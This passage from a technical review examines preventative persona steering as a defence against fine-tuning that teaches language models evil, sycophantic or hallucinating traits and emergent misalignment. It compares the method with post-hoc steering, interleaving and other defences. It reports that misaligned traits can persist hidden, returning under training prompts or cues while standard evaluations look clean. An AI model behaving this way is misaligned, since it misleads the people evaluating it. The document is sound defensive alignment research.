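The updates stop when $w = t - a$. If $t = 4$, $a = 3$ and the model starts at $w = 0$, its initial error is 1 instead of 4, because steering accounts for the other 3. With $\eta = 0.5$, $w$ goes to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 and approaches 1. When the developer removes the vector, the trait level is 1.

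| Coefficient $a$ | Loss before training, vector on | Trait level after training, vector on | Trait level after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

By the end of training, all four models fit the training data perfectly with the vector on, so the developer cannot use the final training loss to choose the right coefficient. The difference shows only after the vector is removed. With a coefficient of 6, steering adds more of the trait than the training answers contain, and the weights learn to offset the excess.

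### Steering on clean data

Developers often don't know whether a dataset will teach a bad trait, so they may use the method when there is nothing to prevent. With $t = 0$, the toy model's weights end at $-a$, so a coefficient of 3 leaves a trait level of −3, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would have left it at 0. More generally, a model that starts at level $b$ and trains on answers at the same level ends at $b - a$.

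Chen and Arditi, two of the researchers who introduced persona vectors, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three medical datasets. The first contained mistaken answers that bring out bad traits, the second contained normal answers, and the third contained answers the model had generated itself, so that fine-tuning on them would not shift its behaviour. They steered at every layer and tried a range of coefficients for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

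Without steering, neither clean dataset made the model develop any of the three traits. With steering, the evil score stayed at zero, and the sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their starting levels to about zero. MMLU accuracy barely changed. The model had almost nothing to learn from the self-generated answers, so the vector must have caused the fall in that case, as the toy model predicts.

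The evil result is less informative than it looks because the judge's scale stops at zero, so a model at −3 would get the same score as a model at 0. Sycophancy also had little room to fall, since Grant and colleagues scored the same model at only 1.6 out of 100 before fine-tuning. Hallucination is the most informative of the three because the model started at 20.4. They also trained the model on optimistic answers. The original model scored 77.7 for optimism, which left plenty of room to move in either direction. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 88.7, while fine-tuning with the optimism vector lowered it to 67.5.

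The experiment suggests that using the method on clean data does little damage to general knowledge. It provides less evidence about the other effects of pushing a trait below its normal level. For example, a model that makes up less than it did before might also decline questions it could have answered, and MMLU would not detect this because the model only has to choose among the listed options.

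### Evidence from a real model

Grant and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on why the method works. In their main experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on the malicious answers raised the evil score from about 0 to 91.7, and preventative steering with a coefficient of 2 held it to 33.3. On a milder version of the data, the score was 34.3 without steering and 1.3 with it. This fits the toy model, in which the same $a$ removes a larger share of the problem when $t$ is smaller.

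The toy model also predicts that the final level does not depend on the starting weights. When $a = 3$, a model that begins at $w = 4$ should fall to 1, just as a model that begins at 0 rises to 1. Grant and colleagues took a model that had already learned to be evil and trained it again on the same malicious answers. With a coefficient of 2, its score ended at roughly 30, which was 61 points lower than after a second round of ordinary training. At every coefficient they tried on both this model and a fresh one, steering reduced the two scores by amounts within 2.8 points of each other. The method can therefore remove a trait as well as prevent it, even when the training data strongly exhibit the trait.

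They also measured the push of training along the evil direction. At layer 20 they took the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation and reversed its sign, which gives the direction in which gradient descent would move the activation. They then computed its cosine with the trait direction:

$$C = \cos\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{h}},\ \mathbf{e}\right)$$

A positive value means that training pushes the model towards the trait. The average was 0.0122 without the vector and −0.0214 with it. The values are small because the activation has thousands of dimensions and most of the gradient is unrelated to the trait. The change of sign means that a coefficient of 2 corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where steering adds more of the trait than the data contain.

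The toy model continues to match the real run through training. In the toy model with $t = 4$ and $a = 6$, the push with the vector on starts at −2 and shrinks to 0. Measured with the vector off, the push grows from 4 to 6 over training, because the weights move further from the data. In the real run, the cosine with the vector on went from −0.0226 to −0.0040, and with the vector off it rose from 0.0122 to 0.0308. Cosines measure direction and not size, so only the pattern can be compared.

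Training changes a model's weights rather than its activations directly, so this cosine is only indirectly linked to what the model learns. To check the link, the researchers took single steps of plain gradient descent on 100 sequences. At layers 20 and 24, steering turned the resulting change in activations away from the evil direction for every sequence.

They also intervened in the backward pass, with no vector added in the forward pass. When they forced the gradient's component along the evil direction to point away from the trait at every layer, the evil score after one pass through the malicious data was 0.5, compared with 90.0 without the intervention. When they forced it to point towards the trait, harmless data produced a score of 97.7, though the intervention also severely damaged coherence. The same interventions along a random direction had almost no effect. So the sign of this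 component along the evil direction does influence what the model learns.

### Where the illustration is too simple

In the toy model, the push is zero and the loss before training is lowest at the ideal coefficient. In the real model, the push changed sign at a coefficient between 0.5 and 0.75, and the loss was lowest at 0.75. But with a coefficient of 1, the model still learned a lot of the trait, with an evil score of 63.3. The score fell to 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9, well past the coefficient where the push is zero.

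An experiment by Grant and colleagues helps explain the gap. They removed the gradient's component along the evil direction at every layer, so that training didn't push the model either way along it. The model still became almost as evil as usual, scoring 89.6 instead of 90.0. It can evidently learn the trait through directions other than the one the researchers extracted. Preventative steering therefore has to reverse the push along the evil direction, not just cancel it, perhaps because a deficit along that direction can offset some of what the model learns along others.

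A single trait level cannot describe the steered model after training. With the steering vector turned off, its activations were further from the evil end of the trait direction than the original model's, yet 30% of its answers still scored 50 or more for evil. When asked how it handles conflicts between groups, it gave answers that scored 0, 44 and 90.

The layers after the steered one are also nonlinear, so adding the vector changes their outputs in a complicated way. This changes the gradient in every direction, including those unrelated to the vector. Combining preventative steering with removal of the gradient's trait component raised the evil score after one pass through the data from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below 90.0. About 70% of the protection remained, which means that much of the method's effect comes from something the toy model leaves out.

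The model may learn to associate the trait with the vector, so that it is evil only when the vector is present and behaves normally without it. Association alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because any distinctive vector should then work. Training with a random vector of the same length left the evil score at 98% of the undefended model's, and a rescaled sycophancy vector left it at 95%. Context does play some part, however. Switching from the training system prompt to a different one for testing lowered the steered model's score from 33.3 to 4.8, but lowered the undefended model's by only 6.7 points. A developer who tests under a new prompt could therefore easily miss a trait that returns under the old one.

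The vector may also encode properties other than the trait, such as a tendency to brevity. The steered model would then write shorter answers than those in the training data, and training would adjust the weights to compensate. Once the vector is removed, the model's answers would be too long. The same reasoning applies to tone, confidence or anything else mixed into the vector. This hypothesis follows from the cancellation argument, but the experiments above do not test it directly.

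### Choosing the coefficient and the layers

Researchers cannot measure $t$ directly from a dataset in the units of the vector, so they train with several coefficients and compare the results. Kaczér and colleagues tried whole numbers from 1 to 5 with an evil vector and chose 5, which gave the strongest and most consistent reduction in emergent misalignment. Smaller coefficients could also make the answers considerably less coherent, even though they change the activations less.

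Grant and colleagues looked for a steering coefficient that blocks the harmful trait without blocking everything else. They rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, so that the data taught a harmless habit along with the harmful one. At a coefficient of 1, the evil score was 61.1 and 96.5% of the letters in the model's answers were capitals. At 2, the score fell to 32.5 and the share of capitals to 57.9%. At 3, they fell to 18.4 and 11.5%, so the model had hardly learned the harmless habit. The toy model does not explain why steering also blocked the capital letters, which have no obvious connection to malice.

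Grant and colleagues chose a steering coefficient of 2 because the resulting loss of the harmless habit was closest to that under inoculation prompting, which requests the unwanted trait in the training prompt. A developer can use the same test with any harmless habit and any limit on the acceptable loss. The chosen coefficient varies by model and trait, and their rule gave 3 for evil in Qwen2.5-14B, 6 for evil in Llama-3.1-8B and 9 for hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B. The coefficient can also be too high, and a model trained with a coefficient of 100 produced only gibberish.

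Most of these experiments steer at one layer. Grant and colleagues use layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and the layer at the same relative depth in other models. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steer Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination, following earlier work on steering finished models. They had no earlier results to follow for Qwen2.5-14B, so they scaled these depths to layers 34 and 27 of 48 without searching for better ones.

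Steering at one layer left much of the trait in place in their experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning on data full of each trait produced trait scores between 89% and 100%. Tang and colleagues tried coefficients up to 3, and these are the scores at 3:

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Each score comes from a single run. Chen and Arditi, who steered at every layer, brought hallucination down to its original level in a model that was learning new facts. Their data were also different, so the number of layers may not be the whole explanation. It could still matter, because earlier layers may go on learning the trait when only one layer is steered. When Grant and colleagues added the vector at one layer and measured the push at all of them, the push turned away from the trait only at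 that layer and later ones. Steering at every layer requires a smaller coefficient, because the additions accumulate in the residual stream.

### Knowing the trait in advance

Above all, the developer needs to know which trait the data will teach, because a vector for the wrong trait may do very little. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, the sycophancy vector only reduced the evil score from 91.7 to 81.4, even at a coefficient of 5. The evil vector worked better against sycophancy, lowering that score from 94.1 to 59.2 at the same coefficient, though the sycophancy vector lowered it slightly more at 1.5. This asymmetry would be hard to predict from the names of the traits.

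Emergent misalignment makes this requirement more demanding, because before its discovery a developer who fine-tuned a model on insecure code would have had no reason to prepare an evil vector. Now that the effect is known, one broad vector can work for many kinds of data. Kaczér and colleagues used the same evil direction for code, legal, medical and security data, and it reduced emergent misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model by an average of 96.6%. They consider companies that let customers fine-tune models on their own data and may not be able to spot the danger by reading the examples. Such a company could apply the evil vector to every job, and the clean-data results make this more reasonable. Protecting against many traits at once may be harder, since their vectors would add up and could interfere with each other.

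The cosine $C$ can be computed before training with one forward and backward pass over a few hundred examples. Computing it without the vector shows whether the data push towards the trait, and adding the vector shows whether the chosen coefficient reverses that push. It correctly predicted that the evil vector would work against sycophancy and that the sycophancy vector would fail against evil. In Qwen3-4B, the hallucination data pushed away from the extracted direction even without steering, so there was no push towards the trait to reverse. Preventative steering then failed almost completely, with a score of 98.5 compared with 99.2 for ordinary fine-tuning.

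But the check can also mislead. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector reversed the push at a coefficient of about 1.1, but even a coefficient of 9 only reduced the score from 99.3 to 86.0. The sycophancy data had a slightly negative cosine from the start, but steering still worked against them. A bad result is a reason to reconsider the vector, but the trained model still needs to be tested even if the result is good.

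The developer also needs a vector that represents the trait in this particular model. When Grant and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to be evil, it refused nearly every time, so the direction they extracted separated refusals from normal answers. Training with that vector gave no protection against learning the trait. They then computed a vector from Qwen3-4B's activations on evil answers written by a larger model, and this one worked. Adding a vector to the original model and looking for the trait is a sensible test, but a vector that fails it may still work in training. A pirate-speech vector produced no pirate speech when they added it to the finished model, yet it almost entirely kept the model from learning pirate speech.

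If the wanted skill overlaps with the unwanted trait, steering may block some of both. For example, a new fact resembles a made-up one in that the model has to state something its earlier training did not support. The cancellation argument also assumes that the training answers are fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers while it is being steered, and Kaczér and colleagues found that steering with an evil vector in this setting stopped the model from learning mathematics.

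## The two methods compared on the same task

Chen and Arditi tried both methods on one task, teaching a model new facts without increasing its tendency to make things up. This is a hard test because the wanted skill overlaps with the unwanted trait.

### The fact-learning experiment

Chen and Arditi had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, too recent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to have learned them. Claude then rephrased each fact as 20 question-and-answer conversations, which gave 20,000 training examples. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on these examples with and without preventative steering. They also steered the model trained without steering post hoc, by subtracting the hallucination direction while it answered. They applied both methods at every layer and tried a range of coefficients for each.

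The model answered 20 open questions ten times each, and a judge model (GPT-4.1-mini) scored the 200 answers for hallucination from 0 to 100. The model also answered one question about each new fact, in a wording it had not seen in training, and the same judge compared its answer with the truth. MMLU tested general knowledge.

The table compares the two methods at equal hallucination, using the coefficient at which each brought the score back to the original model's level. Comparing them at the same coefficient would mean little, because the coefficient plays a different role in each. Either method can also look harmless if its coefficient is too small to have an effect.

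| | Coefficient | Hallucination score | Accuracy on new facts | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | about 20 | 6% | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | above 20 | 93% | 100% |
| Post-hoc steering | 2.0 | about 20 | 37% | 36% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | about 20 | 79% | 84% |

The original model gets 6% right because some later events are easy to guess from earlier ones. Fine-tuning without steering raises this to 93%, a gain of 87 points. Post-hoc steering keeps 31 of those points (37 − 6), or 36%, and preventative steering keeps 73 (79 − 6), or 84%. Out of 1,000 facts, the model gets about 560 fewer right with post-hoc steering than without steering, and about 140 fewer with preventative steering.

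Preventative steering did not reduce MMLU accuracy at any coefficient tested. Post-hoc steering reduced it substantially, so its damage extended beyond the new facts.

### Why learning true facts can raise hallucination

Other researchers have also found that training a model on true statements can make it less truthful. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained new knowledge. The models learned these examples more slowly than those consistent with their existing knowledge, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned them. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies with similar results for long-form writing and for individual claims in instruction data.

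Chen and Arditi's explanation is that nothing in a training example marks it as true. A correct statement about 2024 and an invented one are both improbable given what the model learned before, and training has to make either one more probable. It can do this by storing the particular fact in the weights, or by making the model more willing to state things it has no grounds for. The second change helps with all 20,000 examples at once. Soligo and colleagues describe the same choice between a narrow and a general solution in emergent misalignment. With preventative steering, the vector supplies the general willingness, and the weights still have to learn the facts.

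Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, favour a different explanation: new facts interfere with similar old ones. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. In their main experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they trained the model only on known facts.

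They then taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes for names. Accuracy on real places fell 39 points from its peak after a million name-like places, but at most 4 points after a million codes. This suggests that the model hadn't just picked up a habit of answering without grounds, since it could not have known either kind of place and the codes should then have done as much harm as the names. The loss was also greater when the invented names were more like real ones. At 10,000 facts, it was 2.1 points for pure codes and 10.3 for name-like places, with mixtures of the two in between.

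This is good evidence about forgetting, but Chen and Arditi measured confident, invented answers to open questions. A model may start giving such answers only because it has become less cautious, without losing facts such as which country Milan is in. The same training run could cause both changes. A hallucination vector can plausibly stand in for the lack of caution, but there is no obvious reason it would protect the model's knowledge of Milan. The stable MMLU scores suggest that forgetting was not a large problem in Chen and Arditi's experiment, although MMLU is multiple choice, and choosing the right option is easier than recalling an answer unprompted.

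### Why post-hoc steering cost more

The one-dimensional illustration in the previous section predicts that both methods give the same trait level. Ordinary fine-tuning ends with the trait level $t$ in the weights, and subtracting $a$ afterwards gives $t - a$. Preventative steering puts $t - a$ in the weights directly. Any difference between the methods must therefore come from the vector's effect on everything except the trait, which the illustration leaves out.

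The likely reason is that the post-hoc model runs with steering that was absent during its training, while the preventatively steered model runs without steering once training is over. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains this geometrically. A model's activations on ordinary text cluster in a limited region, which the later layers handle reliably. Steering moves activations along a straight line that eventually leaves this region, and capability falls as they get farther from it. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, so the shifts accumulated.

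Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, gave the same reason and tested a remedy based on it. They worked with Llama-2-chat-7B and measured capability with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 open-ended questions, each with follow-ups. Vectors strong enough to make the model safer could cost about one point, a loss they compare to halving the computation spent on pretraining. They then trained the model while adding steering vectors at random, and penalised any difference between its predictions and those of the original, unsteered model on ordinary requests. The penalty was

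$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{v}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathbf{v}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_{\mathbf{v}}$ is the steered model's probability distribution over the next token, $p$ is the original model's, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. After this training, the steered model's MT-Bench score was only 1.5% below the original's, and 44% fewer jailbreaks succeeded. Practice with the disturbance removed most of the damage, as one would expect if unfamiliarity had caused it. The model may instead have learned to ignore the vectors on ordinary requests, but that too would be a way of getting used to them.

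Unfamiliarity probably does not fully explain the accuracy losses in the fact experiment. Subtracting the hallucination direction should make a model less likely to state things it has weak evidence for, which may include facts it saw only in a short fine-tuning run. That would explain why accuracy on the new facts fell so far. It does not explain the fall in MMLU well, because MMLU tests older knowledge and only requires choosing among listed answers. The experiment did not include a control that steered the same model with a random vector of the same length. Such a control would help separate the two causes, because a random vector disturbs the activations without targeting hallucination.

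The word "undisturbed" also needs a qualification. The preventatively steered model's weights adapted to a vector that was then removed, so its training and deployment conditions do not match either. The mismatch is probably milder because the model was pretrained entirely without a vector, and deployment returns it to those conditions. It still lost about 140 facts, and the overlap between learning a fact and inventing one could explain that loss too.

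### How far the result carries

The experiment covers one small model, one trait and one judge. The gap between 37% and 79% is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, since the sampling error on 1,000 questions is about 1.5 percentage points, but another training run might give different figures. The point at which the researchers matched the two methods is less certain than the accuracies, because the hallucination score rests on only 20 questions. If a different set had shown the post-hoc model returning to its original level at a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 2.0, the model would presumably have kept more of the facts.

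The same judge scores both methods, so its errors distort the comparison less than they otherwise might, but they could still favour one method. For example, post-hoc steering away from hallucination may make a model hedge. If the judge marks hedged but correct answers as wrong, post-hoc steering will look worse at recall than it is.

The form of post-hoc steering matters more. Chen and Arditi subtracted a constant amount at every layer, and a gentler method such as capping, which leaves most ordinary activations alone, might have kept more facts. In other studies, post-hoc steering has often had little effect on capabilities. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), it typically changed accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by less than 5%, although one listed MMLU change reached 12.3 points. Herbster and colleagues' target method lowered Llama's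 MMLU score by 16 points when they steered towards honesty, but largely preserved its capabilities when they steered towards compassion. The effect of post-hoc steering on capabilities depends on the trait and the technique, so the 36% and 84% figures do not describe how the two methods compare in general.

There are few other results to compare these with. Tang and colleagues also tried both methods, but they applied post hoc steering to the original model and preventative steering to a fine-tuned one, so the two conditions never reach the same trait level. The reason to expect the ranking to hold in other models is that its explanation does not depend on anything specific to Qwen or to hallucination.

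### Practical trade-offs

Accuracy is only part of the choice. The two methods also make different demands on a developer, before and after deployment.

| | Post-hoc steering | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Activations, every time the model runs | Activations and weights, during fine-tuning only |
| Cost per request | Close to zero | Zero |
| Reversibility | Immediate, by removing the vector | Requires the old weights or a new training run |
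| Adjustment per user | Yes, even within one batch of requests | No, one setting for everyone who uses the weights |
| Trait discovered late | Can start at once | Requires another round of fine-tuning |
| Need to foresee the trait | No | Yes, before training starts |

The two methods use almost the same amount of computation per request. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations for each token. Steering after deployment by adding a vector of about 4,000 numbers at each of 30 layers takes 120,000 more, or about 0.001%. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) also reports that fixed vectors add almost no computation at run time and that the work is in preparation, since each new concept needs its own examples and vector. Preventative steering needs the same vector plus a full training run for every coefficient the developer wants to try.

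A bigger difference appears when a developer publishes the model's weights. Steering after deployment needs separate code, which the developer can't make other people run, and anyone who wants the trait back can leave it out. Preventative steering puts the protection in the weights, so every copy has it and it is harder to undo. Even if the developer trained removable adapters, deleting them would delete the new skill along with the protection.

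Post-hoc steering is much better suited to adjustment per user, because preventative steering would require a separately trained model for each setting. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) built chat interfaces on Gemma-2-9B with steering strengths from −100 to 100. In one version, the system changed the strength according to the user's latest message, and in another, according to which of several responses the user preferred. Stickland and colleagues suggest applying the vector only when a small classifier, reading the activations in the early layers, flags a request as suspicious. Most users would then avoid the side effects of steering, unless the classifier misjudged their request.

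Preventative steering can still reduce a trait that is discovered late. In the retraining experiment by Grant and colleagues, it lowered the existing trait by 8.9 points at a coefficient of 0.5 and by 88.4 points at a coefficient of 9. But a retrained model has to be tested again, and its other behaviour may have changed. Stickland and colleagues make this their main argument for steering after deployment. Customers build products around a model's behaviour, and further fine-tuning to fix one fault can change the results for all of them.

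### A late discovery at OpenAI

The case for acting at run time is strongest when a developer discovers a trait after training has begun. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced much of the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and the habit had also spread to responses without it.

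OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When staff tested it in Codex, the company's coding tool, the references to goblins had returned. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them, and published a command for users who preferred to keep them.

That fix was a prompt, not a vector, but post-hoc steering shares the advantages that mattered here. It can start the same day, apply to one product, and be turned off for users who don't want it. Preventative steering would have required someone to foresee a fondness for goblins. It also might not have worked well, because the habit developed during reinforcement learning, where Kaczér and colleagues had trouble with preventative steering.

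### A foreseeable trait in a published model

Suppose a medical publisher wants to fine-tune an open 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 facts about newly approved drugs and give the weights to hospitals to run on their own machines. The publisher can foresee the trait, hallucination, because research already links it to training on new facts. The publisher cannot count on every hospital to run steering code, and nobody needs a setting that increases hallucination.

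If Chen and Arditi's figures carried over, the preventatively steered model would answer about 790 of 1,000 questions about the new drugs correctly and the post-hoc model about 370, with both equally prone to making things up. To get the higher accuracy, the publisher would need a few extra training runs. At the speed of Grant and colleagues' runs, 20,000 similar examples would take about an hour for each coefficient. The preventatively steered model's 21% error rate is still too high for a hospital. Ordinary fine-tuning got only 7% wrong, so the publisher would have to ask how many of the errors come from the steering itself.

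## Whether a model steered in training still learns its task

In the fact-learning experiment, preventative steering kept the model from learning some of the new facts, but that task overlapped with the trait. Kaczér and colleagues compared steering with other defences on a wider range of tasks, including some unrelated to the trait. A defence that a company applies to every customer's fine-tuning job must not stop ordinary models from learning.

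The researchers required a defence to prevent emergent misalignment, keep answers coherent and let the model learn harmless tasks. They also required it to let the model learn any narrow behaviour in the training data, even a harmful one. This last requirement is the most debatable.

### The five defences

Preventative steering added an evil direction at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B with a coefficient of 5. Inoculation prompting used the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant." during training.

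Two other defences add a penalty to the training loss. KL regularisation penalises the model when its predictions on the training data move away from the original model's, and LDIFS does the same for its activations. Both penalties apply to good changes as well as bad ones.

The fifth defence, interleaving, mixes harmless questions and answers into the training data. In the main comparison these came to 5% of the original data. Kaczér and colleagues tried a random sample, and also a method for picking the most useful examples. For each candidate they computed the loss of the answer under an aligned model, $L_a$, and the average loss under several deliberately misaligned models, $L_m$, and ranked the candidates by

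$$s = \frac{L_m - L_a}{L_a + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ keeps very small values of $L_a$ from dominating the ranking. An answer with losses of 1.0 and 1.5 scores about 0.5. A high score means that a misaligned model finds the answer improbable, so training on it should pull the model away from misalignment. None of the misaligned models had been trained on the dataset under test. Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, which made the fine-tuned model less coherent on general questions, so the researchers removed those with a keyword filter.

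### Results on the harmful datasets

They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on each of the four harmful datasets described earlier and tested it on the same general questions. To see whether it had learned the narrow task, they also asked it 30 held-out questions from the same field as its training data. The table's first two columns of figures are averages over the four datasets, and the last four show how often the model's answers to the held-out questions were both harmful and coherent.

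| Defence | Fall in emergent misalignment | Incoherent general answers | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 18.1% | 51.6% | 22.7% | 51.7% | 16.8% |
| Preventative steering | 96.6% | 4.1% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 29.7% | 6.2% |
| Interleaving, selected | 94.3% | 13.4% | 52.8% | 21.7% | 52.4% | 18.2% |
| KL regularisation | 91.5% | 1.3% | 25.7% | 8.7% | 35.8% | 6.6% |
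| Interleaving, random | 87.2% | 18.5% | 51.7% | 21.2% | 52.0% | 17.2% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42.4% | 14.0% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 52.5% | 14.7% |
| LDIFS | 2.0% | 17.8% | 53.0% | 22.0% | 51.3% | 17.7% |

Steering and selected interleaving performed similarly on emergent misalignment, and each did better on two datasets. The 2.3-point gap between them is too small to show which is better, because each figure comes from a single training run. Kaczér and colleagues also chose the coefficient of 5 using the same datasets and questions, which probably makes steering look slightly better than it is. But they kept that coefficient for the 32-billion-parameter model, where steering reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 98.4%, so the effect does not depend on tuning to one model.

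Steering also improved coherence scores, but part of the improvement may have come from the model learning less of the bad advice. On legal questions, the judge rated 31.9% of answers incoherent after training on harmful answers, compared with 0.6% after training on good ones. The training procedure was identical, so the judge may have been marking some bad advice as incoherent.

The general questions may also miss some misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that behave well on standard questions but show broad misalignment again when a prompt contains cues from their training data. These include models treated with inoculation prompting or later fine-tuned on harmless data. The excellent scores for steering and interleaving come from questions without such cues. The model that Grant and colleagues steered likewise seemed far less evil under a new prompt than under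 its training prompt.

### The effect on the narrow task

Steering did not stop the smaller model from learning to write insecure code, but it blocked most of the harmful legal and security advice and over 40% of the harmful medical advice. Steering had a greater effect on the larger model, whose rate of harmful answers fell from 56.7% to 46.3% on code, from 31.3% to 0.9% on legal questions, from 64.3% to 3.2% on medical ones and from 25.3% to 2.1% on security ones.

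Kaczér and colleagues don't explain why code is the exception. One possible reason is that the researchers extracted the evil direction from conversation. Steering along it may make malicious advice much more likely but have little effect on whether a Python function lacks an input check, in which case training would still have to change the weights to produce insecure code.

Selected interleaving kept the narrow behaviour in all four fields, so a model can learn to give dangerous medical answers without becoming malicious in general. Interleaving mixes good answers to general requests into the training data. A generally malicious model would predict those answers badly, so training favours a model that gives harmful answers only about medicine. Steering instead acts on every training example, including the medical ones, so it weakens the pressure to learn the narrow behaviour as well as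 the general trait.

A lower coefficient can give a better balance, but only for some datasets. These are the shares of harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter model at each coefficient the researchers tried:

| Coefficient | Medical data, general questions | Medical data, medical questions | Legal data, general questions | Legal data, legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
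| 1 | 2.5% | 52.6% | 9.5% | 13.7% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 49.5% | 7.2% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 48.8% | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 41.9% | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 29.7% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

With the medical data, a coefficient of 1.5 removes over 90% of the emergent misalignment and leaves the narrow behaviour almost intact. No setting does that for the legal data, where a coefficient of 1 already removes about 40% of the narrow behaviour and still leaves 9.5% of general answers misaligned. With the code data, more than half of the answers to general questions are incoherent at coefficients of 1 and 1.5, compared with 19% with no defence and 3.4% at a coefficient of 5. A company that has to choose one setting for every customer would therefore tend to choose a high coefficient.

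### Whether losing a harmful skill is a cost

Whether a steered model should learn its task depends on who is fine-tuning it and why. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on its old advice leaflets without noticing that many are dangerously out of date, the clinic is better off if the model fails to learn them. Selected interleaving would give the clinic a model that behaves well on general questions but gives harmful medical answers about half the time. That is arguably worse than an obviously broken model, because a routine check would be less likely to catch the problem.

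Other customers want the narrow behaviour. A security firm might train a model to write vulnerable code so that it can test its scanners, and a medical school might want plausible wrong diagnoses for an exam. These customers would pay for a fine-tuning run and get a model that had barely learned the task.

The narrow scores are also a proxy for whether a defence blocks useful material that resembles the trait, which matters to more people. On this question, the evidence against steering is stronger than the harmful datasets alone suggest. When Grant and colleagues wrote malicious answers in capital letters, steering against malice also kept the model from learning to write in capitals. A real dataset with some bad medical answers will also contain correct drug names and sensible phrasing, and a steered model might learn less of those. Kaczér and colleagues did not test this, because they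 measured harmless learning only on datasets that contained nothing harmful.

Their conclusion that selected interleaving is currently the best defence depends on counting the narrow task as something to preserve. Based on the supervised results, someone who only wanted to prevent harm could reasonably prefer steering, especially in the larger model. In that model, interleaving 5% of selected data reduced emergent misalignment by only 86.5% on average, not much better than a random sample at 81.9%. Interleaving needed 50% extra data to match steering, at 98.3%, although the narrow behaviour still survived. Inoculation prompting also did much better in the larger model, reducing emergent misalignment by 79.6%, but it weakened the narrow behaviour in every field except code.

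### Harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues chose two harmless supervised tasks that the original model performs badly on, so that if a defence held the model close to its starting point, the model would fail to learn them.

The first is arithmetic with redefined operators. In the hardest version, + means subtract, − means multiply, × means divide and ÷ means add. The expression (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 becomes 2 × 6 − 2, then 1/3 − 2, and finally 2/3. The untrained model got essentially none of the problems in this version right, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 37.7% and steering with the evil vector 39.2%. On the two easier sets of swapped operators, steering was 4.9 points better than ordinary fine-tuning on one and 2.5 points worse on the other. These differences look like noise in single runs. Models trained with KL regularisation scored no more than 1% on any version with redefined operators,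 although they did well with the normal ones.

The second task is answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Answers had to match the reference exactly. The untrained model scored zero, possibly in part because it phrased its answers differently. Across five random seeds per setting, steering during training raised the score from 40.7% to 48.9%. The gain grew steadily with the coefficient, and scores varied between seeds by about one point or less, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

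Surprisingly, an evil vector helped the model read Faroese. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the vector may act as a regulariser, making it harder for the model to overfit the training examples, but they say the benefit could also be an artefact of their set-up. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control, because if it helped as much, the benefit would not depend on the evil trait. KL regularisation also did no harm on this task, scoring 44.6% in a single run, so its failure on redefined arithmetic may be a poor guide to how it would perform on ordinary customers' tasks.

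Steering therefore did no measurable harm to supervised learning when the task was unrelated to the trait. In the fact-learning experiment and on the harmful datasets, where the task and the trait overlapped somewhat, the model learned less. Two tasks in one model family are a small sample, but the pattern is consistent.

### Reinforcement learning on school mathematics

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, in this case with the vector on. A scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely.

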